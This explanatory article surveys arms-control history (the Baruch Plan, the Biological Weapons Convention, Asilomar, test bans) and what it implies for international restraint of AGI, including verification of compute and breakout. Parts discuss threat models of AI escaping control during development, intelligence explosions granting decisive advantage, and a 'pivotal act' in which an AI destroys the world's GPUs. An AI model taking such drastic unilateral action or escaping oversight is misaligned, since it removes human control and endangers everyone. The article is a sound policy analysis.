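# Arms control precedents in the debate over restraining AGI

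## What is arms control, and why does it come up in debates about AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of that work. Some people who expect AGI fear that it could escape human control, and others fear that the first state to have it could upset the balance of power. Both groups have asked whether states could agree not to build it, or to build it slowly. They have looked to arms control, meaning agreements between states that limit the development, testing, number, spread or use of weapons. States have made such agreements about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and about lesser weapons such as blinding lasers. Some of the agreements failed, others took decades, and a few have held well. People disagree about whether that record gives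 any reason to think that states could limit AGI.

The debate over AGI concerns restraint in general, which means deliberately forgoing, slowing or limiting a technology that people could build. Arms control is only one way to achieve it. A government can restrain its own industry by law, and a profession can declare a moratorium, which is a temporary and often voluntary halt to an activity. Writers sometimes stretch the term "arms control" to cover companies. In June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* described the AI company Anthropic as urging its rivals towards "AI arms control". A pledge among companies counts as restraint if they keep it, but it binds no state, and the history of treaties is only loosely relevant to it.

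### Why both sides argue from history

No state has yet joined a treaty that limits the development of AGI, so neither side of the debate can cite one that worked or failed. Calls for limits have grown louder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly, and he listed loss of control over AI systems among the risks. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published the same month, the campaigner Miotti (2026) called for an outright ban on superintelligence.

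Governments have done much less than that, and none of the following steps limits what anyone may build. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that a few days earlier the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, though *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work.

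The accord's name can mislead, because "super intelligence" may mean any AI in recent American documents. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* included a White House statement that the two leaders had agreed on the term.

There is no AGI treaty to examine, so people draw lessons for AI from precedents, or past attempts at restraint. Most of these come from the nuclear field. Writers have compared AI to electricity, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that nuclear weapons have become the favourite comparison. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing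 AI. Gibbons thinks the comparison is misdirecting policy, while Hatz argues that it is useful even where the two technologies differ. The comparison appeals to people because the atomic bomb is the clearest case of a technology that frightened some of its makers and that rival governments raced to build anyway.

### The forms of arms control

Arms control can reach a weapon at different points in its life, from the underlying technology through production to use in war. The think tank study CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) sorts agreements along roughly these lines, and it counts non-binding and even unspoken understandings as arms control if they restrain what states do. Five forms matter for the argument about AGI:

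- A ban on development forbids states to make the weapon at all. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons.
- A limit on numbers lets states keep the weapon but caps how many they have. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, held each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads.
- A limit on spread, or non-proliferation, keeps a weapon from states that do not yet have it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 most of the world's countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, while five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs.
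- A test ban leaves existing weapons alone and hinders work on new ones. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.
- A ban on use governs conduct in war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids states to use poison gas and germ weapons against each other but does not forbid them to own any.

Which of these forms would help with AGI depends on the danger one has in mind. Someone who fears that a system could escape its makers would want limits on development, because the escape may happen during training or testing, before a ban on use would apply. Someone who worries mainly about the balance of power might settle for equal ceilings, or for non-proliferation if their own country is among those that keep the technology. States would have to give up the most under limits on development, so a well-kept ban on using a weapon is rather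 weak evidence that they would keep a ban on building one.

### Dual-use technology, compute and checking

AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, or both beneficial and dangerous ones. CNAS gives this as the reason a complete ban on military AI is probably unachievable, though it thinks limits on particular applications are possible. Nuclear physics, chemistry and biology are dual-use too, and Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, chose their five case studies of security agreements for that reason. A treaty on a dual-use technology has to draw a line between permitted and forbidden uses, or its members lose the benefits along with the dangers. For nuclear energy, the line is drawn, with some difficulty, between power stations and bombs. A line for AGI would be harder to draw, because a system that can do nearly all intellectual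 work can presumably do the dangerous kinds.

Compute is the part of AI that most resembles a weapons material. It is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Several of the works Hatz reviews treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium needed to make a nuclear bomb. Data centres and their power supplies are large and visible. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) suggests that an agreement could require data centre operators to produce logs of how they used their chips, and that later chips might prove cryptographically what they had done without revealing the details of the training.

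Proposals like these concern verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, such as inspections, declarations and satellites. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon criticise people writing about AI for often conflating two kinds of verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether anyone is diverting material from a country's civilian nuclear programme to weapons. Under an arms control treaty, rival states check whether the other side is keeping to the limits they negotiated, sometimes with inspectors on the ground and sometimes entirely from a distance. Panda and McKeon add that political obstacles have hindered nuclear verification more than technical ones, and they expect the same for AI.

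Checking also has to be quick because of the possibility of breakout, which means leaving or cheating on an agreement fast enough to gain a decisive lead before others can respond. An agreement protects its members only if they can detect cheating and act on it before the cheater gains that lead. Between two states that each own thousands of warheads, gaining a decisive lead takes a long time, since a few dozen extra warheads change little. Nobody knows how long it would take with AGI. If a modest lead in AI lets its owner speed up all further research, breakout could be quick, and an inspection system fast enough for missiles would then be too slow.

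### The cases that sceptics cite

Before 2023, many of the pessimists were alignment researchers, who work on the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. They and others repeatedly discuss four cases.

The Baruch Plan was an American proposal of June 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority. The Soviet Union would not accept it, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

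Nuclear treaties came slowly. The United States used the first atomic bombs in 1945, but countries did not sign a partial test ban until 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) until 1968, or the first treaty to cut long-range arsenals until 1991.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975 with no system of inspection. The Soviet Union joined it and went on developing germ weapons in secret.

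The Asilomar moratorium began in July 1974, when leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules in February 1975.

Those who disagree with the pessimists cite weapons that states have largely given up, such as poison gas and blinding lasers, and technologies that scientists and governments have held back without an arms control treaty, such as human cloning.

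### Too late, too weak, impossible to check

The four discouraging cases support three separate criticisms of arms control agreements, and one criticism can apply to an agreement when the others do not. People who cite these cases often lump them together as proof that restraint does not work.

The objection that limits come too late rests mostly on the timing of nuclear treaties. A treaty that comes eighteen years after a weapon is no use against a danger that arrives with the first working system. The Asilomar moratorium is a counterexample, because the biologists stopped before anyone was harmed.

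Asilomar instead illustrates the complaint that limits are too weak. The halt lasted about seven months, covered a few kinds of experiment, and left most of molecular biology untouched. A treaty may also be weak because it permits what its critics fear, or because it lapses. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, and the NPT review conference that year ended without consensus, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records.

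Those who argue that nobody can check compliance with arms control usually cite the Biological Weapons Convention. Wasil and colleagues note that it took defectors to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. Critics of the nuclear comparison add that AI is digital and hard to detect. Whether it is harder to detect than a germ laboratory depends on how much compute the dangerous work needs, which is an empirical question about AI that weapons history can't settle.

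The Baruch Plan differs from the other precedents on the list. It was proposed within a year of the first bombs, its terms were strict and it provided for inspection, so none of the three criticisms applies to its design. It failed because the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on it. Sceptics can still use it to argue that agreement will come too late, but the underlying question is whether rivals will agree at all while one of them is ahead.

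Fixing one fault can also make another worse. By Daley's account, in the test-ban talks of early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year because seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake; Nikita Khrushchev had offered three because inspectors might double as spies. The treaty that followed was easy to check partly because it did not cover underground tests, which also made it weaker. Daley expects the same problem with AI, where every increase in assurance may reveal strategically valuable secrets.

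### What a precedent can show

People can agree on what happened in 1946 or 1975 and still disagree about what it implies for AGI. This is partly because a precedent can support three different inferences: that something is possible, that it is rare, or that a particular condition made it work.

The single case of poison gas is enough to show that states can give up a weapon with real military value. CNAS points out that even the threat of gas forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which makes it harder for them to aim and to see the battlefield, and yet most states have refrained from using it. But this case doesn't show how likely arms control is to succeed with another weapon, although people who cite it for AGI sometimes write as though it did.

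CNAS calls arms control "the exception rather than the rule", and few historians would disagree. But estimating how rare it is would require counting the failed attempts and the many occasions when nobody tried, and a list that either side has compiled to make a point won't include these. A low success rate also wouldn't make a treaty impossible, and someone who thinks AGI could kill everyone may reasonably pursue one with a one-in-ten chance.

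Learning what made restraint work requires comparing successes with failures, then asking whether AI has the features that made the difference. CNAS makes this comparison for weapons in general and finds that success depends on how much states want the weapon, weighed against how horrible or destabilising they think it is. Success also depends on practical matters: whether the limit is clear, whether states can comply and check each other's compliance, and how many of them must take part. By these criteria, AGI's military value counts against a limit, and CNAS considers military value the most important factor in whether states want one. The number of states that must take part may count in favour, since few countries can build the most advanced systems. Hatz adds that a failed comparison can also be useful if it shows why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

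Causal lessons are the most valuable of the three and the easiest to get wrong. In a newspaper column, *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (2026), Mahmood argues that past arms control succeeded because it regulated power between equals. But he also allows for agreements in which one country accepted a disadvantage because it could not win the competition, which is a large exception. Nearly all the strategic treaties in question were between Washington and Moscow, so we cannot use them to separate the effect of equality from the effects of other features of that relationship. Mahmood reports that American policymakers want to stretch their lead over China in AI to as much as two years before they negotiate. That plan would delay an agreement if such treaties depend on equality, but it might bring one closer if the weaker side signs when it sees that it cannot win.

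## Who argued from history that AGI could not be restrained?

The alignment researchers who did most to spread pessimism about restraint did not base it on the history of arms control. Yudkowsky (2008), whose work shaped much of the field, argued from his view of what AI is and brought up nuclear weapons mainly to say that AI would be harder to control. Others did argue from nuclear history, but the researchers who first studied that comparison closely reached more mixed conclusions than the people who had been using it. The Baruch Plan, the bioweapons treaty and Asilomar seem to have entered the argument mostly through conversation and online comments. It is hard to find a prominent text from before 2023 that bases the case against AI limits on any of the three.

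### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that began as the Singularity Institute. He wrote the 2008 text as a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection from Oxford University Press. In it he sorted proposals for reducing a risk by how many people must cooperate before they work:

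- A local strategy needs enough will, talent and money in one place to get a particular task done.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group to act in a certain way. The group might be a legislature, a country's voters or the member states of the United Nations.
- A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because one person or a small group can wreck it by refusing.

Yudkowsky thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, is much easier than changing politics across the world. He thought majoritarian strategies sometimes work if their supporters have decades to spend, but warned that history books focus on the movements that had some effect rather than the many more that had none. He considered unanimous strategies unworkable, though he noted that people still propose them.

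He then applied the scheme to technology. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy. Slowing a dangerous one is a majoritarian strategy, which is difficult but sometimes succeeds. Halting or giving up a technology tends to require what he called an "impossible unanimous strategy". He advised asking how much people can speed up or slow down each technology, and which ones they would like to see arrive first.

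Yudkowsky thought a halt would need everybody because a single defector could do so much damage. A majoritarian approach to AI would work, he argued, if the first powerful AI could not cause a global catastrophe by itself and a majority of "Friendly" AIs could protect people from a hostile minority. Friendly AI was his term for AI built so that it does not harm people, and stays that way as it improves itself. He compared this situation to civilisation before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and the rest could do harm, but not on a global scale. Under those conditions, laws could do some good by making researchers publish their safety plans, for example, or by penalising those whose systems caused damage, and the occasional violation would be survivable.

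Yudkowsky did not expect those assumptions to hold. He thought that sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, so the first AI to pass some threshold might be able to exterminate humanity before anyone could respond. In that case, it would not be enough for most developers to be careful. He thought that whether a single defector could do so much harm depended on the technology, and that people could not change this by deciding to. He therefore favoured a very difficult local strategy, in which a small group would build the first such AI, make it Friendly, and rely on it to deal with whatever came later.

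He also described a worse case, which he thought unlikely, where any one AI could destroy humanity and no AI was strong enough to stop people from building more. Only unanimous restraint would help then, and he compared waiting for it to fail to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up.

The scheme is based on how many people must cooperate, and it fails to account for people whom others can compel. A law against murder works fairly well without the consent of murderers, and a coalition of powerful states could in principle stop a holdout from building AGI. Such a coalition would be majoritarian in Yudkowsky's terms, but backed by force. Its success would depend on finding the holdout and taking away what the holdout needs to build AGI.

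On this point Yudkowsky did compare AI with nuclear weapons. To prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, governments need to control only plutonium and enriched uranium. He wrote that the raw materials of AI were already everywhere, even in wristwatches and dishwashers, and that only the knowledge was missing. He asked readers to imagine that cars and ships had already been running on enriched uranium before the physicist Leo Szilard first thought of the chain reaction. He could imagine rules that effectively controlled the few enormously expensive machines then called supercomputers. But laptops eventually become as powerful as earlier supercomputers, so he would not rely on such rules to prevent AI altogether. He would not campaign for them either, because the benefit was uncertain and the whole AI field would fight them.

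The dishwasher example has turned out to be a poor guide, because developers train the most advanced AI in data centres that are much closer to the supercomputers he thought governments could control. His point about laptops is harder to dismiss, because it concerns how the computing power required changes over time.

Yudkowsky's chapter mentions Asilomar, but not as an example of failed restraint. He listed it with the thalidomide births, Chernobyl and the attacks of September 11, 2001, as events that came after the 1955 Dartmouth workshop proposal, where the term "artificial intelligence" first appears. The founders of the field did not discuss safety, and he thought anyone proposing AI fifty years later would have had to discuss it.

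### Shulman and Armstrong on the nuclear race

The earliest evidence that people were using weapons history to argue against AI limits comes from Shulman (2009), who was examining their argument. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, he reported that several authors had called for regulation to slow progress towards machines as capable as people. Various enthusiasts for the "Singularity", a period of extremely rapid change driven by such machines, had replied that regulation would fail because jurisdictions compete. Some drew an analogy with failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman did not name these enthusiasts in his abstract, and he wrote the paper to set out how the two cases differ.

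The first careful treatment of the nuclear analogy came from Yudkowsky's own organisation, the Singularity Institute, where Carl Shulman worked. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong developed the analogy in an extended abstract for a volume on the singularity. They found three important differences between a race to build AI that can improve itself and the race for the bomb.

The first is the size of the military advantage at stake. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating rate, might upset the balance between leading militaries. A state that was a few months ahead could find itself many generations of technology ahead, and perhaps able to disarm nuclear rivals safely. Drones and other automated weapons don't upset the balance in this way, because a state that lags slightly can still deter its rivals with older weapons, including nuclear ones.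 Shulman and Armstrong used the nuclear record to estimate how large a lead might be. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the gaps would have been longer if Soviet spies had not penetrated the Manhattan Project and Britain had not formally taken part in it. With AI, a gap of that size could be enough for the leader to make its monopoly permanent, with far less sacrifice than the United States would have needed to keep the one it held from 1945 to 1949.

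The danger also comes at a different stage. Nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly when someone uses them, whereas an AI might cause a catastrophe during development. The closest nuclear parallel is the worry among Manhattan Project scientists that a test might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. They made informal calculations, concluded that this was extremely improbable, and went ahead. A more formal analysis came only after the tests. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that, because the risk looked so small, the episode is weak evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive military advantage to avoid a serious chance of global catastrophe.

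They expected a race to make such a catastrophe more likely. The winner would take most of the benefit while the whole world bore the risk of an accident, so each competitor would have a reason to trade safety for speed. The states that were most optimistic or most cavalier about the risk would tend to lead. Suppose that ten developers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and that their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With three developers it is about 27 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it makes Yudkowsky's worry about unanimity more precise. It also suggests that a treaty would lower the risk even if it only reduced the number of developers.

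The third difference is in verification and enforcement. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large specialised equipment. AI research, Shulman and Armstrong wrote, needs only skilled people and computing hardware, so verification would involve "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout every member state. When a state breaks a nuclear agreement, others can impose sanctions afterwards. But in the most severe form of the breakout problem, a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might by then be strong enough to ignore them. AI is also dual-use, and modest advances bring such large economic benefits that a complete ban would probably need strong evidence of high risk in the near term.

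The same differences that make an AI treaty harder to reach also give states more reason to want one. States can tolerate one more nuclear power because deterrence has been fairly stable and existing powers protect their allies. But developing a sufficiently advanced AI would in itself expose every state to an accident or to domination by whoever built it. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than they had from nuclear treaties, but would find it harder to coordinate. If the value of seeking a treaty is roughly the gain from a successful one multiplied by the chance of success, then AI raises the gain and lowers the chance, and we can't tell from the comparison with nuclear weapons which change is larger.

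They also suggested that the difficulty might ease with time. If early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, those powers could use the systems to enforce safety rules on everyone else and then proceed slowly.

### "We have a technical problem"

MIRI kept to the local strategy. In October 2013 its leaders discussed their plans with Holden Karnofsky, then of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to the record of the meeting, *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not particularly expect this to change. MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it" by gathering people who could work out the theory and finding money to pay them.

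The blogger Scott Alexander made one of the few arguments from nuclear history by a well-known writer in these years, though only in passing. Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, recalled that H. G. Wells had foreseen atomic bombs in a 1914 novel and thought they would be so terrible that humanity would have to form a world government to prevent their use. Atomic bombs were later built, but no world government was formed. The example is evidence against the view that a frightening technology will produce cooperation by itself, but Alexander was discussing whether AI companies should publish their work, not treaties. Wells's failed prediction is also weak evidence about narrower agreements, since states have reached several of those without a world government.

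Yudkowsky gave his bluntest statement on coordination in September 2021, in an online discussion with mostly anonymous invited participants, and an edited transcript appeared that November. One participant asked whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical or social difficulties, and he answered technical. He said that even if the social situation improved enormously, a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone between three months and two years later, and a handful of major governments could not either if they were unwilling to start nuclear wars over it.

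The participant objected that this sounded like a large-scale coordination problem, since humanity was failing to agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that he had not been considering the possibility of such an agreement. He had written fiction about a world that halted progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only at a single hidden base, but he thought the real world would never do this. Given how much cooperation he thought at all likely, he said, "we have a technical problem".

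The two of them partly disagreed about what to call the problem. If everyone refrained from building AGI, nobody would need to solve alignment in a hurry, so in that sense the problem is one of coordination. Yudkowsky called it technical because he took it as given that coordination would fail. He cited no history to justify this, but he expected that DeepMind would build AGI first, foreign intelligence services would steal the code, and within a couple of years it would reach less careful companies and hobbyists. His remark about nuclear war, however, implies that governments willing to use force might succeed in enforcing a ban. That is a claim about their resolve, not about whether computers are too common to control.

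A participant in the discussion asked whether public fear could slow AI research, and Yudkowsky asked what that would achieve beyond a delay of three months or perhaps two years. The participant cited the genetic manipulation of humans as a precedent, saying that public hostility had surely slowed that research by more than three months. Yudkowsky did not deny this, but replied that the public had been hostile from the start, that its hostility ruled out good uses along with bad ones, and that it had driven the science into other countries. In his view, nobody had directed that fear towards a chosen goal, and fear of AI might just as easily lead officials to conclude that their own government must build AGI first.

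That is a reasonable answer to someone who proposes to manipulate public opinion, but a weaker one to the historical point, because it concedes that a society can hold back a valuable technology for a long time without a clever plan. The argument then depends on what the delay would achieve, which was already Yudkowsky's main concern.

Yudkowsky added a qualification when the transcript was published. The researcher Andrew Critch had reminded him that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, since people who think it impossible won't try. Yudkowsky said that some leaders of the top laboratories would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world, and that he was pessimistic about the period after the technology had spread beyond them.

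### The arguments of 2022

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster. The fourth is that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because graphics processors (the chips on which most AI runs) are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He predicted that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to. He argued that if the most powerful developers all held back, they would only gain time, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. As evidence of how badly cooperation was going, he mentioned that leaders of some large developers, such as Facebook's AI laboratory, openly disdained talk of AGI safety.

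In the next items, Yudkowsky argued that a careful developer gains little by building only a weak, safe system, because someone less careful will build a strong one. He concluded that the first developer to succeed must use its AGI for a "pivotal" act, one large enough to prevent anybody else from building a dangerous system. He gave the example of destroying all the world's graphics processors, though he called this a mild overestimate of the power required and said he was not recommending it. Shulman and Armstrong had suggested something similar in 2011 when they imagined early AI systems enforcing safety rules. In both cases an AI would do the job that inspectors and sanctions do under a treaty. But Yudkowsky thought any AI capable of the job would be extremely hard to align, so having rejected restraint, he was relying on a technical feat that he did not expect anyone to achieve.

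This argument doesn't cite a failed treaty either. Its historical basis, if it has one, is that computer hardware and algorithms have improved and spread for decades, which is good evidence only about what happens when nobody tries to stop them.

Alexander returned to the subject in August 2022 with a post titled "Why Not Slow AI Progress?". Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, summarised three of his reasons for not trying to slow it. First, efforts by safety advocates would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, so other countries and reckless companies would build AGI first. Second, an agreement to avoid such a race would have to include the whole world, and some countries are large, frightening and hard to talk to. Third, campaigning against AI progress would antagonise AI researchers, whose friendship helps safety advocates get heard inside the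 companies.

The first two reasons resemble Cold War arguments against unilateral disarmament, although in Grace's summary Alexander doesn't rely on any particular treaty. The third is specific to AI. Physicists and weapons designers sometimes campaigned for arms control, but the alignment researchers of 2022 lived and worked unusually closely with the people they might have wanted to stop. This gave them a motive to find restraint impractical, which doesn't make their reasons wrong but may help explain why so few of them examined the history.

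Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, is the best source for what people said but did not publish. She said that the people around her had "historically dismissed and ignored" strategies for actively slowing AI. She parodied her colleagues as people arrogant enough to try to build a perfectly good, godlike machine, who nevertheless thought it delusional to try to coordinate large numbers of human beings. The objections she had heard included that slowing AI was futile because everyone would die a few years later anyway, and that convincing AI professors of the danger, let alone much of humanity, was practically impossible. She also sensed an assumption that slowing a technology would be "a radical and unheard-of move".

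Grace called this a one-person view of a large community, and said that things might be different in Washington or elsewhere in Berkeley. Her account is still useful evidence, because the assumption she describes, that people do not do this sort of thing, is a claim about history. She disputed it with a list of technologies that people had held back. The list includes Asilomar and nuclear weapons as examples of restraint, though sceptics count the same events as failures. Whether the seven-month Asilomar moratorium was a failure or something of a success depends on whether the aim was to stop a line of research or to make it safer.

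She suspected that much of the pessimism came from a bad habit of treating every nonzero force as unlimited, so that a delay that could not last forever counted as no delay, and a regulation that missed one dangerous project counted as worthless. Yudkowsky's fourth point is open to this criticism, though he had a reply. If alignment would take much longer than any delay could last, a finite delay is worth little. The disagreement is over how long a delay could last and how long alignment would take, and nobody in 2022 had a good estimate of either.

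Yudkowsky and MIRI later came to support an international halt. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website for Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, discusses how governments might verify that nobody is using AI chips to develop more capable systems. The older argument still appears in *On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, a 2026 online discussion, which includes the claim that dangerous AI may be an inevitable by-product of modern society because the incentive to be first is so strong. The discussion also includes the reply that people who find restraint unimaginable are picturing a public that does not yet believe the danger is real.

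### The argument in premises

None of these writers set out the whole argument with its historical support. A fair reconstruction, joining what they published to the precedents that sceptics commonly mention, would run as follows:

1. One uncontrolled AGI could kill everyone, or one state's AGI could give it lasting power over the rest. No precedent supports this. The fear that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere is the nearest thing, and it proved unfounded.
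2. The means of building AGI will spread, so that more and more groups could do it. The spread of the bomb to five countries by 1964 gives this some support, though Yudkowsky's own point was that AI would spread more easily than the bomb.
3. Limits must be in force before the first dangerous system exists, and states are too slow for that. Here the precedent is the timing of nuclear treaties, over which Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued with the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield.
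4. Rivals will not accept limits while one of them is ahead or hopes to be. The Baruch Plan is the usual example.
5. Some states that do accept limits will cheat, and the others will not find out in time. The Soviet Union's conduct under the Biological Weapons Convention is the precedent for this.
6. Scientists cannot make up for the failures of governments, because their voluntary halts are short and narrow. This is the lesson that sceptics take from Asilomar.
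7. Delay is of little use unless someone solves alignment in the meantime. This is a claim about a research problem, and weapons history has no bearing on it.

The conclusion is that restraint can at best postpone AGI, and that people who fear it should put their effort into making it safe.

Yudkowsky's version rests on only the first two premises and the last. If the first dangerous system is fatal and almost anyone will soon be able to build one, it hardly matters whether the Baruch Plan could have succeeded, and even a record of perfectly kept treaties would offer little comfort. This is probably why he spent so little time on the historical cases. The historical premises become important when someone doubts the second premise. If AGI requires so much compute that only a few states can build it or allow it, those states need only each other's consent, not that of every hobbyist, and past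 negotiations between rival powers are then the best evidence available.

Another difference is that governments can change the third, fourth and fifth premises but not the technical ones. States took eighteen years to reach a partial test ban, but no law of physics prevented them from agreeing sooner. Critch's warning applies most directly to the fourth premise. A government that believes its rivals will never agree has a reason to race, and seeing it race gives those rivals a reason to refuse.

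## Why did the Baruch Plan fail?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs when it proposed the Baruch Plan, and it offered to give them up once an international authority was in control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the episode at length with AI in mind. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had several causes and removing one would probably not have produced an agreement. They know less about Soviet thinking than about American thinking, because historians have written much less about it.

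### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

In the summer of 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to open talks with Moscow before the bomb was ready. He did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement, or in what order states would make concessions. Few people could work on such questions while the bomb was secret, so serious planning began only after Hiroshima. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to study the control of atomic energy.

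The State Department then set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Most of the ideas came from a board of consultants under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. They finished the Acheson–Lilienthal Report in March 1946.

Oppenheimer's group proposed that only an international Atomic Development Authority be allowed to mine uranium, enrich it and run reactors. They rejected the obvious scheme, in which states promise not to build bombs and inspectors visit their nuclear plants. The same facilities can serve power stations or weapons, so inspectors would have to work out what the owner intended. Under the group's proposal, a national uranium mine would be a violation whatever its purpose. The group also feared that an agency that only policed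 states would fall behind the science. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) recounts that they wanted the Authority to be at the forefront of nuclear research so that its staff would recognise new threats.

The Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. It would run the refineries and the plants that produced bomb material, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It would also have its own reactors and laboratories, some for weapons research. States could keep power stations and peaceful research under licence from the Authority, which would supply the fuel.

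The consultants also planned for the scheme's collapse. They wanted the Authority to spread its plants among several countries, so that if it broke up and each government seized the plants on its soil, no single government would have them all. This would not have prevented a nuclear race, but the countries in it would have started roughly level.

The Authority might have run into serious trouble even if the Soviet Union had signed. The plan depended on uranium being scarce, but by the 1950s prospectors had found plenty of it. The plan also relied on "denaturing", or mixing reactor fuel with another isotope (a variant of the same element) so that it could still produce power but could not easily explode. The consultants admitted that a state with enough skill could undo the mixing, and other scientists called the idea impractical within weeks.

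### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and gave the commission his own version on June 14, 1946.

Baruch's best-known change was to call for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which might include atomic attack, and to abolish the UN Security Council veto in atomic matters. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, so one that secretly built bombs could otherwise block any penalty against itself.

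Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann both thought the dispute over the veto was misplaced, because war was the only penalty that could matter if a great power broke the treaty, and other countries could go to war without a Council vote. But Baruch insisted on the point so strongly in public that he left himself little room to concede it. The veto mattered to the Soviet Union because the United States and its allies dominated the Council, and only the veto kept them from using the Council against Moscow.

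Baruch also made a survey of Soviet resources the first step and reduced the role of the Authority. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he left mining and refining to private companies, and the Authority would own or manage only activities potentially dangerous to world security. But the Carnegie Endowment (2005) lists uranium mining among the things the Authority would own. If the Authority had not owned the mines, it would have had to inspect them, and Oppenheimer's group had started from the view that inspection was not enough.

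### The Soviet counter-proposal and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a plan that reversed the order of the steps. States would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy the ones they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two UN committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of scientific information and see that members kept the agreement. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violators under its own laws.

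Under the Soviet proposal, only the United States would have disarmed, since no other country had bombs. It would then have had to rely on Soviet courts to punish Soviet bomb-makers. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians doubt Moscow expected anyone to accept the proposal. It was meant as propaganda, and perhaps also as a way to learn more about the American programme.

The talks continued through the autumn as relations between the United States and the Soviet Union worsened. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, arrived in New York and made conciliatory remarks, then stunned the General Assembly by attacking the plan and Baruch personally. At the end of December the commission voted ten to none for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved very little, because no treaty could control Soviet uranium without a Soviet signature,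 and Moscow could still veto the plan when it reached the Security Council.

By mid-1947 Oppenheimer himself was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the negotiations. The commission stopped work in 1949, and the UN dissolved it in 1952. The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

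### Who would go first?

The American and Soviet plans differed most over the order of steps. The United States could not simply trade its bombs for the Soviet Union's secrets. The table simplifies the steps in the American proposals and shows the Soviet order in the last row for comparison.

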